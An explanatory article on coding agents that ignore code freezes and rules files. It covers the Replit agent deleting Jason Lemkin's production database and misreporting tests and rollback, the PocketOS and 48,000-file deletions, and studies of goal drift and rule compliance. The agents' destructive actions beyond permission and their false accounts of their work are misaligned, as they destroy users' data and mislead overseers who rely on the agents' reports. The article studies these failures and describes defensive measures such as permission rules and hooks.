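# Coding agents that ignore code freezes and standing project instructions

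## The Replit agent and Jason Lemkin's database, July 2025

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop to complete a software task. The software around the model, called the scaffold, sends it the user's request and some background about the project. The model then outputs text, which is either a reply to the user or an action, such as a command to run. If it is an action, the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the record of the session and sends the longer record back to the model for the next step. One request can lead to dozens of these steps.

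The model works only from the text in its context window, which holds a limited amount. An instruction given in the morning can affect a command in the afternoon only if the instruction, or a summary of it, is still in that window.

Athrappully (2025) explains in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* that a code freeze is a period in which nobody may change the code, usually so that a team can test a release or get through a critical period. Companies often enforce a freeze by switching off permission to merge changes. Someone working with an agent may have no such permission to switch off, and instead gives the agent a standing instruction, one that should hold for the rest of the session or project.

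The user can type the instruction into the chat or write it in a rules file, a text file that the scaffold loads into each session. Replit uses a file named replit.md, which its agent reads into context and can also edit. Either way, the model receives the instruction as part of the text in its context. If the agent then acts against the instruction, an outside observer can't tell whether the instruction had dropped out of the context window, the model had it but disregarded it, or the model treated the action as something the rule did not cover.

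### The experiment and the deletion

Replit runs a browser-based service on which people build and publish applications by describing what they want to an agent, a practice its users call vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, an investor who does not write code, founded SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. In July 2025 he set out to build a commercial-grade application using only Replit, with no developer. After three and a half days he had spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan. In a SaaStr post on Day 7, he put his chances at 50/50. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

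Lemkin had problems with the agent well before the deletion. *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) lists his posts by date. In that timeline, Lemkin started on 10 July and by 13 July was complaining that the agent had added fictional people to the database and overwritten it without asking. On 15 July he began isolating each day's changes to protect what already worked. By 17 July he was wondering in public whether his code freezes would hold.

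LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces the post that made the case famous, dated 18 July and headed Day 9. Lemkin wrote that he had got up early the day before, keen to continue despite Replit "constantly ignoring code freezes". By the end of that day he and the agent had rewritten the core pages. After that, he wrote, the agent deleted the production database, which held the application's live data. A screenshot of the agent's reply shows the command, `npm run db:push`, and lists the loss as 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies.

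Press accounts disagree about the day of the deletion. Gil, in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, puts it on day 8, while Athrappully dates it to 18 July, day 9. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* says Lemkin discovered it on Day 9. Lemkin's own posts, as counted in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, put Day 8 on 17 July. These accounts are probably compatible. Rebholz describes a working session that ran past midnight, and Tianzhou (2026), in *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, times the command at 4:26 AM, which someone who had been up all night could easily call "yesterday". The "12 days" in some headlines is the length of the whole experiment.

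Lemkin described fabricated data that apparently predates the deletion, although several accounts say the agent invented 4,000 users to hide the deletion. He was complaining about invented people on 13 July, and his post about fake data, fake reports and false unit-test results describes 17 July. (A unit test is a small automatic check that one piece of a program works.) The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) lists the 4,000 fictional records among the agent's other errors and doesn't link them to the deletion. Lemkin did allege that the agent hid the deletion and again reported that tests had passed. He wrote that he found out when a batch job failed and he pressed the agent to explain.

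The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature could not restore databases. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data using the rollback. He was working on Replit again by 19 July. On 20 July he wrote that nobody could enforce a code freeze in an application like Replit, and reported that the agent had broken his freeze again seconds after he posted.

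### What Lemkin had told the agent

The best-known detail of the story is that Lemkin gave his order eleven times in capital letters, but it is less clear what the order was. The Register quotes him, from a video on LinkedIn, as having told the agent eleven times "not to do this". He had just mentioned the database of fictional people, so "this" may well mean making up data. In the account that SaaStr later published, the eleven warnings are about code changes during a freeze. *Oopsie Replit AI deletes massive amounts of code and data*, from the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs, describes eleven commands not to touch production, but Lemkin doesn't mention eleven orders to leave the database alone in either account.

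The directives that the agent repeated back in the screenshots are broad. The agent was to make no more changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change before making it. Most people would take those to cover a command that rebuilds a database, but an agent has more room to misjudge a general ban on changes than a ban on touching one named thing.

It is also unclear where Lemkin gave the instruction. Tianzhou writes that it was in replit.md, in which case the scaffold should have loaded it into the session. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, in a thread copied on frontpage, relayed a suspicion that Lemkin had mentioned the freeze only in chat. Neither provides the file or a record of the session, and Tianzhou was writing fourteen months later for a company that sells database controls. The Stack pointed out at the time that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts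 or the full sequence of events, which would answer the question.

### What the evidence shows about the cause

Lemkin's posts are good evidence of what he saw because he wrote them as events happened and attached screenshots. Another commenter in the Hacker News thread suspected that he had staged or inflated the story for attention, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the central fact on 20 July, saying that an "agent in development deleted data from the production database". He also said that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation, which would explain its false answer about rollback. Neither he nor the company had publicly explained at that point why the agent ran the command.

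The widely reported explanation came from the agent itself. When Lemkin questioned it, it generated a list of admissions, which 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes at some length. According to the agent, it saw empty database queries, "panicked", ran commands without permission and destroyed the data. When a language model is asked "why did you do that?", it produces a plausible continuation of the conversation, so these admissions should not be read as a confession. The model may have the text of the session to draw on, but it has no record of the computation that selected the command.

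The exchange itself gives reasons to doubt the agent's account. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin asked whether the agent had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze", and the agent replied in nearly the same words. When he asked it to rate the severity on a 100-point scale, it answered 95. The agent also said Lemkin shouted "No" and "Stop" immediately, but too late to help, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that he caught the problem through a failed batch job. The agent's descriptions of commands and query results may well be right, and someone with Replit's logs could check them, but the logs couldn't confirm that it "panicked".

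In a post that NDTV quotes, Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened". Neither the July 2025 coverage nor SaaStr's own account quotes a finished postmortem or a server log. In September 2026, Tianzhou was still describing Lemkin's evidence as a chat transcript. The cause is unknown from these sources, and each of the three explanations has some support.

In a post of 18 July, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, Lemkin complained that he could not get a freeze to last "for more than a chat or two", even with a richer prompt. This could be because the rule faded from the agent's context, or because the agent still had the rule but gave more weight to the newest request. The agent quoted the directive when questioned, which makes complete loss less likely, but it could have picked up the wording again from a file or from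 Lemkin's angry messages after the event.

That the agent had the rule and broke it is how the agent's own text tells the story, and most of the press followed.

The least-discussed possibility is that the agent misjudged the rule's scope. Tianzhou describes `db:push` as a wrapper around the database commands DROP and CREATE, which delete and build tables. A developer may run such a command many times a day while designing an application, on a scratch database that holds nothing of value. An agent that considered the command a routine development step, not covered by a code freeze, would have acted as this one did. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the mistake was easy to make because Replit's setup at the time used the same database for scratch work and the live application.

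### Why the freeze was only a request

Replit acknowledged in its announcement of the fix, excerpted by PulseAugur, that its apps had until then used a single database for both development and live customer data. Users could set up a second database by hand, but Lemkin had not. In SaaStr's account, he partly accepts the blame, writing that it never occurred to his team that the development and live databases would be the same.

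The agent needed no special access to reach the live records. It had permission to write to the database because building the application required it, and Lemkin's declaration of a freeze did not revoke that permission. Replit had no freeze setting that could revoke it, and SaaStr described enforcement as "simply impossible within Replit's architecture". The only protection for the records of 1,206 executives was Lemkin's instruction in the agent's context window, if it was still there.

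A block on writing to live data works the same way whether the model has forgotten the rule, disregarded it or misread it, so not knowing the cause matters less when choosing a remedy. Lemkin drew a similar lesson in a post on 22 July, writing that anyone using agents must know exactly what data the agents can touch, "because they will touch it" (quoted in SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up*, 2025).

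### What Replit changed

Masad's post of 20 July announced several measures at once, and they do quite different jobs.

Separating the databases is the change that would have prevented the loss. The same command would have damaged a development copy and left the live records intact. Replit first offered the separation as a beta for new apps, according to Plushcap's summary of the announcement, *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*. In The Cyber Express' *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025), a spokesperson said the agent "cannot modify production data under any circumstance" but urged caution with any outside systems that developers connect themselves.

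Replit makes nearly the same promise in its documentation today. The agent cannot modify the production database, though for most apps it can view the live data through a read-only copy. It can still add or delete tables and columns in the development database, and those changes carry over to production when the user publishes. Replit flags the changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a migrated copy, and applies them only after the user approves. The agent's changes can therefore still affect live data, and a user who approves them without reading them could lose a column of records.

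The protection covers the production database that Replit manages. If an app's owner has connected a different database, the agent's access depends on that connection's permissions. Some apps also continued to share databases after the fix. When a user copied an app under Replit's earlier system, the copy kept the original's database connection, so both apps and their published versions used the same database. Replit shut down those shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

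Restoring a project to an earlier state limits the damage from an agent's mistake but doesn't prevent the mistake. It was also the one safeguard that already worked in July 2025, when Lemkin used it to recover his records. Replit now says that each checkpoint, a saved state of the project, includes the files, the conversation with the agent, the configuration and the contents of the database, and that the user can restore them all with one click. The quick-start guide that The Stack quoted in July 2025 already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Database coverage was therefore a smaller improvement than SaaStr's account suggests in presenting it as a change made after the incident.

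Masad also promised to make the agent search Replit's documentation before answering. This addresses the false statement about rollback, which gave Lemkin a bad night, but it would not have prevented the deletion.

Only the planning mode, which Replit later released as Plan Mode, relates to the freeze. Masad introduced it with the words "We heard the 'code freeze' pain loud and clear". In this mode the user can discuss and outline work while the agent makes no changes to the code. If Lemkin had been able to switch to it when he declared his freeze, and had stayed in it, the agent should not have run the command. But the mode lasts only as long as the user keeps it on. Someone who wants the agent to keep building one part of an application while leaving another alone has to return to the ordinary mode, which Replit named Build mode, where the exclusion is again just an instruction in a prompt.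 SaaStr similarly wrote that the planning mode would have let Lemkin keep asking questions during the freeze but "wouldn't seem to truly enforce code freezes".

### The criticism of Lemkin, and his own later view

The Stack's writer called the affair a storm in a teacup, doubted that a pet project a few days old should be called "production", and asked why Lemkin had believed the agent about rollback when the documentation contradicted it. The point about stakes is fair, since Lemkin conceded, in a remark Tianzhou quotes, that the application was not yet in commercial use and that the result could have been much worse a few weeks later.

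The criticism about rollback is right but limited, and Lemkin came to agree with it. He told Fortune that, knowing what he had since learned, "the same things would have happened", except that he would have challenged the agent's claim and discovered it was wrong. Reading the manual on rollback could have spared him the hours in which he thought the data was gone, but it would not have stopped the deletion. Replit was also selling the service to people who cannot code, and the agent is the obvious place for them to ask.

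Lemkin became slightly less enthusiastic about the fixes over time. He replied "Mega improvements - love it!" on the day Masad announced them. He later told Fortune that they were good and important steps, but that vibe-coded apps were "not quite there today" for many commercial uses. SaaStr's account says that separating the databases closed the main hole, but that code freezes still can't be enforced on any platform of this kind.

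Lemkin kept using Replit anyway, partly because he knew it and doubted that its rivals were much better. A little over 100 days after he began using it, he reported on SaaStr that he had nine apps in production on Replit. He had never managed to finish his first project.

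## Two deletions in 2026: PocketOS and the 48,000 files

Replit's main fix after Jason Lemkin's loss was to give its agent a separate database to work on. In two widely reported deletions in 2026, the user already had a separate copy for the agent, but the agent destroyed the originals.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. The agent that deleted the database was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Another company makes Cursor, and Anthropic supplied only the model, although Mallett (2026) writes in *An AI Agent Wiped a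 Company Database* that Anthropic operates Cursor.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the live system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which the hosting company Railway stores a database, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program send commands to a service without a person logging in. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request with the volume's ID, and the deletion took nine seconds.

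Smith (2026) gives a different account in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*. He writes that the agent found a key to Amazon's cloud service, used it to delete the database and then looked for the backups. His article centers on an interview with the head of a company that sells credential controls. Railway's own statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, matches Crane's post on the Railway token and the exact request. Railway confirmed these details even though Crane was publicly blaming the company at the time and they reflected badly on its product, which is good evidence that Smith's version is wrong.

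Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, because Railway kept them inside the volume. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume would do this. The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

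On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces the post. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups", whether or not customers set up their own, and that the agent's request had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He writes that the customer got all the data back.

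### What the PocketOS agent had been told

Crane writes that he had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, in addition to those in Cursor's system prompt (the instructions a scaffold places ahead of the conversation). He doesn't reproduce his rules. When he asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted two rules. One, in capitals and with an expletive, forbade guessing, and the other forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them.

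Git is a program that records successive versions of a project's files. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the second rule did not literally cover what the agent did. In its answer, the agent applied the rule anyway, calling the deletion "far worse than a force push", a git command that can overwrite a team's shared history. Most people would also extend the rule this way, since someone who forbids the lesser damage surely doesn't want the greater. But the agent did so after the deletion, and there is no evidence that it had done so before.

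The rule against guessing fits better. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the live system used the same volume. If that is true, it broke one rule because it was wrong about what it was deleting. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* urged caution because part of the story is the chatbot's own report, and the reasons for distrusting the Replit agent's admissions apply here too. Railway could check the request and the token, but not whether the agent had guessed.

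The agent probably still had the rules. A scaffold normally sends the system prompt again at every step, and Crane found the agent's quotation consistent with the wording Cursor has documented. So the agent more likely broke a rule or misjudged one, but the evidence doesn't show which. Crane also describes a case from December 2025 in which the agent clearly had the instruction. A Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the order, then immediately ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed the failure to a bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves its plan.

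### The 48,000 files, September 2026

The second deletion is less well documented. The accounts go back to one developer's Reddit post, which had already disappeared when TechRadar covered it on 25 September 2026 in *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Antipov (2026) cautioned in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that nobody had independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

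The developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), which summarises Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026), he told Claude Code to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the original working environment unchanged. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the test copy itself, called the "mirror". An existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new script that would first delete the old mirror.

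The mirror contained 614 directory junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary Windows subfolder but points to a folder elsewhere on the disk. If `mirror\data` is a junction pointing to `live\data`, anyone who opens `mirror\data` sees the live files, and anyone who deletes a file there deletes the live file. A safe cleanup script has to check whether each subfolder is a junction and, if it is, remove the pointer without going inside. According to the developer's analysis, the agent's script left the junctions in place, followed them and deleted what it found.

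The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files in 103 seconds. According to Antipov, 7,332 of these belonged to the old mirror and were meant to be deleted. The developer identified the other 48,218 as live project files. The script also reached the folder where Git stores a project's history. Git could still list thousands of file names afterwards but no longer had the contents needed to restore them, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on another machine. After the script had finished, the agent told him (in translation), "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something."

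The agent probably didn't ignore the instruction to leave the originals alone. The task required it to clear out the old mirror, and it pointed its script at the mirror. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to the agent treating junctions as real folders, which fits the developer's analysis. This is closest to misjudging what the rule covered, but the agent may have understood the rule and been wrong about which files its script would delete. It could also have lost the instruction by the eleventh job, but that wouldn't explain much, since the same faulty script would have deleted the same files either way. A more careful agent would have taken the instruction as a reason to look for junctions first.

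A user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, described a similar accident in *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*. A command to remove one small temporary folder appears to have erased the whole workspace. The user's best explanation was that the folder's name was dropped as the command passed through several programs, so the deletion applied to everything.

### Breaking a rule that is still in context

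Neither deletion clearly shows an agent disregarding a rule that it had and understood. In March 2026, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues set up an experiment in which this could be observed more directly, described in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. Goal drift occurs when something in an agent's surroundings pushes it away from the goal in its instructions and towards a competing one. Rauno Arike and colleagues had already studied it in 2025.

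They tested three small, fast models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. Each worked through twelve programming requests in a small codebase. The scaffold placed a rules file, AGENTS.md, in the system prompt, and the file contained a rule that favoured one value over another. For each pair of values, the researchers tested a rule favouring each side. They ran each version with and without pressure, meaning comments in the code that argued against the rule. Some comments were casual advice from a colleague and others looked like official warnings. Each model did ten runs of each version.

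| Values in conflict | Rule favouring the first value | Violations when comments argued for the second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility and privacy | Pass on user records without anonymising them | GPT-5 mini went from none to nearly every step; Haiku 4.5 also drifted strongly |
| Convenience and security | Write test-account passwords into the code | Rose over the session for GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 |
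| Efficiency and security | Reuse an earlier login check instead of repeating it | GPT-5 mini rose from 0% to 100% by step 9; the other two stayed low |

GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 almost always kept to the rule when it favoured privacy or security and the comments argued against it, which is the asymmetry in the title. Grok Code Fast 1 was the exception. It broke the privacy rule under pressure and told the user that it was exporting records without anonymising them.

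Pressure had a larger and more consistent effect than the number of steps. Violations tended to rise over a session, mostly in the runs with pressure, where the agent also encountered more and more of the comments. In the convenience experiment, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke the rule increasingly often even without pressure. Saebo and colleagues used a second model to check for violations that the agent had explicitly planned. Planned violations did not show the same rise in those runs, so the violations there may have been plain mistakes. They did rise for GPT-5 mini in the efficiency experiment, where by step 9 every violation was explicitly planned.

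That last result is strong evidence that an agent can knowingly break a rule that is still in its context. The rule was in the system prompt and was hard to misread, because each step offered a choice between two options. However, an agent might take an official-looking notice in the code for a newer instruction from the same organisation, in which case its mistake was about whom to obey.

The experiment can't show what happened at PocketOS or in the stock-options project. Nobody has reported comments in either project that argued for deleting anything, and at least the PocketOS incident involved a different model. The rules in both incidents also protected the user's data, so they were more like the rules that GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 tended to keep. Saebo and colleagues warn that their codebases were small, their rules somewhat contrived and their analysis of causes limited.

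### What the proposed safeguards would have changed

Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement has to come from the services an agent calls. He asked for tokens with narrow permissions, confirmation before destructive actions, and backups stored separately from the data.

**Narrow credentials.** Crane complained that every Railway token was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab answered that tokens could be limited to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required. A staging-only token would have saved the database, but Crane needed his to manage domains, presumably those of the live service. A token limited to the live project might still have been able to delete its volume, so he needed one that could only change domains. The only option in Abdelwahab's list with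 permissions that specific is meant for outside apps acting on a user's behalf.

Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's dedicated connection for AI tools, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of operations, and claims that an agent cannot "go rogue" when using it. This connection would not have restrained an agent that found an old token in a file and contacted Railway directly.

In the September case there was no token to restrict. The equivalent safeguard is a sandbox, which limits the folders that an agent's commands can access. A sandbox that allowed changes only inside the mirror should have stopped the script at the first junction, provided it checked where each path led. Claude Code has a sandbox, but Antipov points out that it works on Windows only through WSL2, a Linux system inside Windows.

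**Confirmation.** Crane wanted a step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as an approval by text message or email. This would probably have worked at PocketOS if the message named the production database and not just the volume's ID. It would have helped the stock-options developer less, because a request to delete the old mirror would have looked reasonable to him. A trial run that listed the files without deleting them might have alerted him, since it would have shown more than 55,000 files where he expected about 7,000.

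Railway instead added a 48-hour delay to deletions through its API, during which the customer can cancel them. Automated scripts that call the API with nobody there to confirm still work. The dashboard already had this delay. Railway's chief executive told Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", but another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window did not apply to the API. If the delay had been in place, Crane could have undone the deletion himself that afternoon.

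Both victims kept their backups where the agents could delete them. PocketOS had them on the volume that the agent deleted, and the stock-options developer had his Git history inside the project folder. Reddit users told him he should have regularly pushed his work to a remote service such as GitHub, which would have let him recover everything up to the last push. The remote copy also needs protection from the agent, because an agent with permission to force-push can overwrite the history there.

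## How often agents follow rules files

Crane's complaint that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" applies to rules files too. Three studies from 2026 measured how often agents follow them.

### How a rules file reaches the model

When a session starts, Claude Code looks for files named CLAUDE.md in the folder where the user launched it and in every folder above that one. It combines them, starting with the broadest in scope, and sends them to the model after the system prompt as a user message, much like something the user typed. Anthropic describes the file in its documentation as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that if two instructions conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily.

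The scaffold passes the text of the rules file to the model without interpreting it. If CLAUDE.md contains the line "never edit `billing/`", Claude Code doesn't lock that folder, and the model decides at each step how to act on the instruction.

Some rules never reach the model. A CLAUDE.md in a subfolder loads only when the agent reads or edits another file there, so an agent could delete the subfolder with one shell command without ever receiving the rule against it. By default, Claude Code also skips a project's AGENTS.md if the project has a CLAUDE.md. This failure is the easiest to check for, because `/context all` lists the files that loaded at launch.

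Users who inspected Claude Code's requests in 2025 found an added reminder that the rules file "may or may not be relevant" to the task, which gives the model a reason to discount a rule. Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 doesn't mention the reminder, so it is unclear whether current versions still send it.

### One simple rule in 1,650 sessions

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions to test whether the agent followed a rule that is hard to misunderstand. The agent had to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. A script then counted these comments in the finished code.

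Without the rules file, the agents added the marker to none of 1,669 functions. With a 250-line CLAUDE.md that had the rule near the top (the reference condition), Claude Sonnet 4.6 added it to 67.7% of functions. The file clearly works, but the agent still missed about a third of the functions, even though the rule takes almost no thought to follow.

The agent probably still had the rule when it left functions unmarked. Of the 1,150 main sessions with a rules file, 756 had at least one omission, and after the first omission the agent still marked 55% of the remaining functions. An agent that had lost the rule would be unlikely to start following it again, although it could have copied the marker from its own earlier code. In the 112 sessions where the agent acknowledged the instruction, it still left the marker off 28% of the functions. It is harder to rule out that the agent misjudged the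 rule's scope, because code of this kind often contains tiny unnamed functions and an agent might think the rule wasn't meant for those.

Compliance depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Functions per session | Functions marked | Change in odds with each further function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health-check endpoint | 1.0 | 82.6% | Too few functions to measure |
| Button component | 1.2 | 84.4% | Too few functions to measure |
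| Login system | 16.0 | 72.7% | No clear overall trend |
| Sidebar refactor | 17.5 | 45.1% | 4.5% lower |
| New analytics page | 15.0 | 71.3% | 16.9% lower |

The refactor was the only task that reorganised existing code. McMillan warns against concluding from it that agents follow rules less often when they edit old code than when they write new code, because the two tasks differed in many other ways.

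Averaged over all the tasks, the odds of compliance fell by 5.6% with each function the agent wrote. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 80% compliance means odds of 4 to 1. Writing ten functions would multiply those odds by about 0.56, reducing them to about 2.25 to 1, or 69% compliance.

Compliance in real sessions didn't decline this smoothly. In half of the sessions with an omission, the first came by the fourth function. On the analytics page, compliance in files for reusable interface components fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards, but it stayed high throughout in page and layout files. In the login task, compliance dipped early and then recovered.

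McMillan hadn't planned to test for the decline and noticed it while analysing the data, so it needs independent replication. It appeared in the same direction with Claude Opus 4.6 and in a second codebase. It occurred without any arguments against the rule in the project, unlike the goal drift that Saebo and colleagues provoked.

The rate also varied between models. Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, marked only 54.9% of functions in the reference condition. Opus 4.7 marked 82.0%, but it ran on a newer version of Claude Code that let it reason longer by default, so the improvement could have come from the model or from the new settings. In some sessions, Opus 4.7 also asked a question instead of writing code.

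### Whether shorter files help

Anthropic advises keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines, because longer files use up context and "reduce adherence". McMillan found no sign that longer files reduced adherence. Compliance was 60.0% with a 25-line file, 65.2% with 100 lines, 67.7% with 250 and 64.0% with 500.

Neither moving the rule within the file nor adding more instruction files made a detectable difference. McMillan also added a contradicting rule to AGENTS.md, banning ordinary comments inside functions. Compliance was 64.1% with the contradiction and 63.7% without it. The statistical evidence favours "no effect" for length and for the contradiction. For position and number of files, the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about six percentage points.

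McMillan's result suggests that agents don't miss one clear instruction just because a few hundred lines surround it. Someone whose agent keeps ignoring such a rule probably won't fix the problem by trimming the file. The result doesn't refute the advice to keep files short, though, because McMillan lengthened the file by adding text around one simple rule and measured only whether the agent followed that rule. A 500-line file with forty demanding rules, several of which apply to the same edit, would be a much harder test.

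An agent can also miss the marker through inattention, because the marker is something it has to add. It breaks a scope exclusion only by doing something it was told not to do. The 67.7% therefore doesn't mean that an agent told to stay out of a folder will go into it a third of the time.

### Compliance with real projects' rules

Real projects have a wider mix of rules. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared rules files from public GitHub projects with the commits (saved sets of changes) that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex made while those files were in force.

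One language model picked out instructions whose effects would be visible in a commit, and another wrote a checking script for each. A script was kept only if it passed at least two test examples and an independently generated script largely agreed with it. In the end, 2,053 instructions could be checked against at least one relevant commit.

The average compliance rate was 59.8%, but few instructions had rates close to that. In the commits checked, agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. If this pattern is real, a developer who sees an agent follow three rules still can't reliably predict whether it will follow a fourth.

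This result calls for caution because half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and about a quarter had exactly one, which can only give a rate of 0% or 100%. When Voria and colleagues looked only at instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% still had a rate of 0% or 100%.

The checking scripts are a bigger problem. One of the researchers inspected 94 of them and found that only 67 (71.3%) correctly checked the instruction. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the rules file as a literal requirement. If a rule is "use descriptive names, such as `invoiceTotal`", a script that requires `invoiceTotal` will fail nearly every commit. Other scripts reported compliance whenever they found no evidence of a violation. These errors push results towards "never" or "always", so faulty scripts could account for some of the split. Looking only at instructions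 with more commits doesn't remove the faulty scripts.

The study also lacks a comparison like McMillan's sessions without a rules file, so some of the "followed" instructions may describe what the agent would have done anyway. It can't detect violations of rules such as "run the linter" or "do not touch the production database" because they leave no trace in a commit.

Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) avoided that last problem in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* by recording everything the agent did. Their benchmark, SWE-CC, has 500 tasks in which an agent fixes a bug in one of twelve open-source projects and prepares the fix for submission. They turned the projects' contributor guidelines into 823 small checking programs. One guideline, for example, limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters. Two experienced engineers reviewed 150 of the programs and judged 87.2% of them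 sound.

The agents violated 43.1% of the policies that applied to their work when they received only the web address of the guidelines and an instruction to look there first. They tried to fetch the guidelines in 28.9% of runs and obtained any of the text in only 12.6%, so most of the time an agent that broke a policy had never seen it.

In a second setting, which is closer to a rules file, Dang and colleagues put the policies in a local file and told the agent to read it, which it did in 91.6% of runs. Compliance rose to an average of 64.4% with one scaffold and 67.0% with another. The agents still violated about a third of the applicable policies, even though the policy text was usually in their context.

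The rules file helped most with a project's arbitrary habits. Compliance with commit conventions rose from roughly 60% to nearly 90%. Compliance with programming style barely moved from 84%, because the models already write conventional code.

Policies on AI-assisted contributions, such as disclosing which AI tools were used, had the lowest compliance rates, at 31% or less even with the file. Part of the shortfall comes from the benchmark's design, because eighteen of the policies call for human involvement, such as certifying that a person has read and understood the change. An agent working alone can't honestly do that.

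In the runs that fixed the bug, 50.3% of the violations were in how the agent worked, such as committing without running the tests, and not in what it submitted. Someone who reviewed only the finished code would miss them.

SWE-CC tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. The makers of at least three of these have since released newer generations (GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro). The newer models may well do better, but these results can't show by how much.

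### Checks that don't depend on the model

Crane wanted enforcement to come from the services an agent calls. The scaffold and the project's own tools can provide it too.

A permission rule sets which actions the scaffold allows, refuses or asks the user about. Anthropic says that Claude Code enforces these rules itself, and that instructions in a prompt or CLAUDE.md don't change what it allows. Rules that refuse an action override rules that allow it, so a user can't ban a whole class of commands and then make an exception for one of them.

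A hook is a script that the scaffold runs at a fixed point, such as just before the agent edits a file. It can inspect the proposed action and block it. This makes hooks more flexible than permission rules, but the user has to write the script correctly.

A linter is a program that scans code for forbidden or missing patterns. It would be ideal for enforcing McMillan's marker, since the script that scored the experiment could just as easily reject any function without it. Teams often run linters and tests automatically on the server that hosts their shared code and refuse to merge a change until it passes.

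McMillan recommends hooks, linters and merge checks, and Voria and colleagues tentatively suggest similar tools for rules about workflow, but neither study measured how much they help. Linters and merge checks also run after the agent has done the work. They can keep bad code out of the shared version, but saving Lemkin's database or PocketOS's would have taken a check that ran before the command.

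### Turning "do not edit this folder" into a hook

Suppose a project's CLAUDE.md contains the line "Do not edit anything in `billing/`". To enforce it in Claude Code, the user first writes a short script. This one is a simplified variation on an example from Anthropic:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
target=$(jq -r '.tool_input.file_path // empty')
case "$target" in
  billing/*|*/billing/*)
    echo "billing/ is off limits. Ask the user first." >&2
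    exit 2 ;;
esac
exit 0
```

Before each edit, Claude Code sends the script a description of the proposed change. The second line uses a small program called `jq` to extract the file's path. If the file is inside a folder named `billing`, the script prints a reason and ends with exit code 2, which blocks the edit. The agent receives the reason and can try something else. Exit code 0 means the hook doesn't block the edit.

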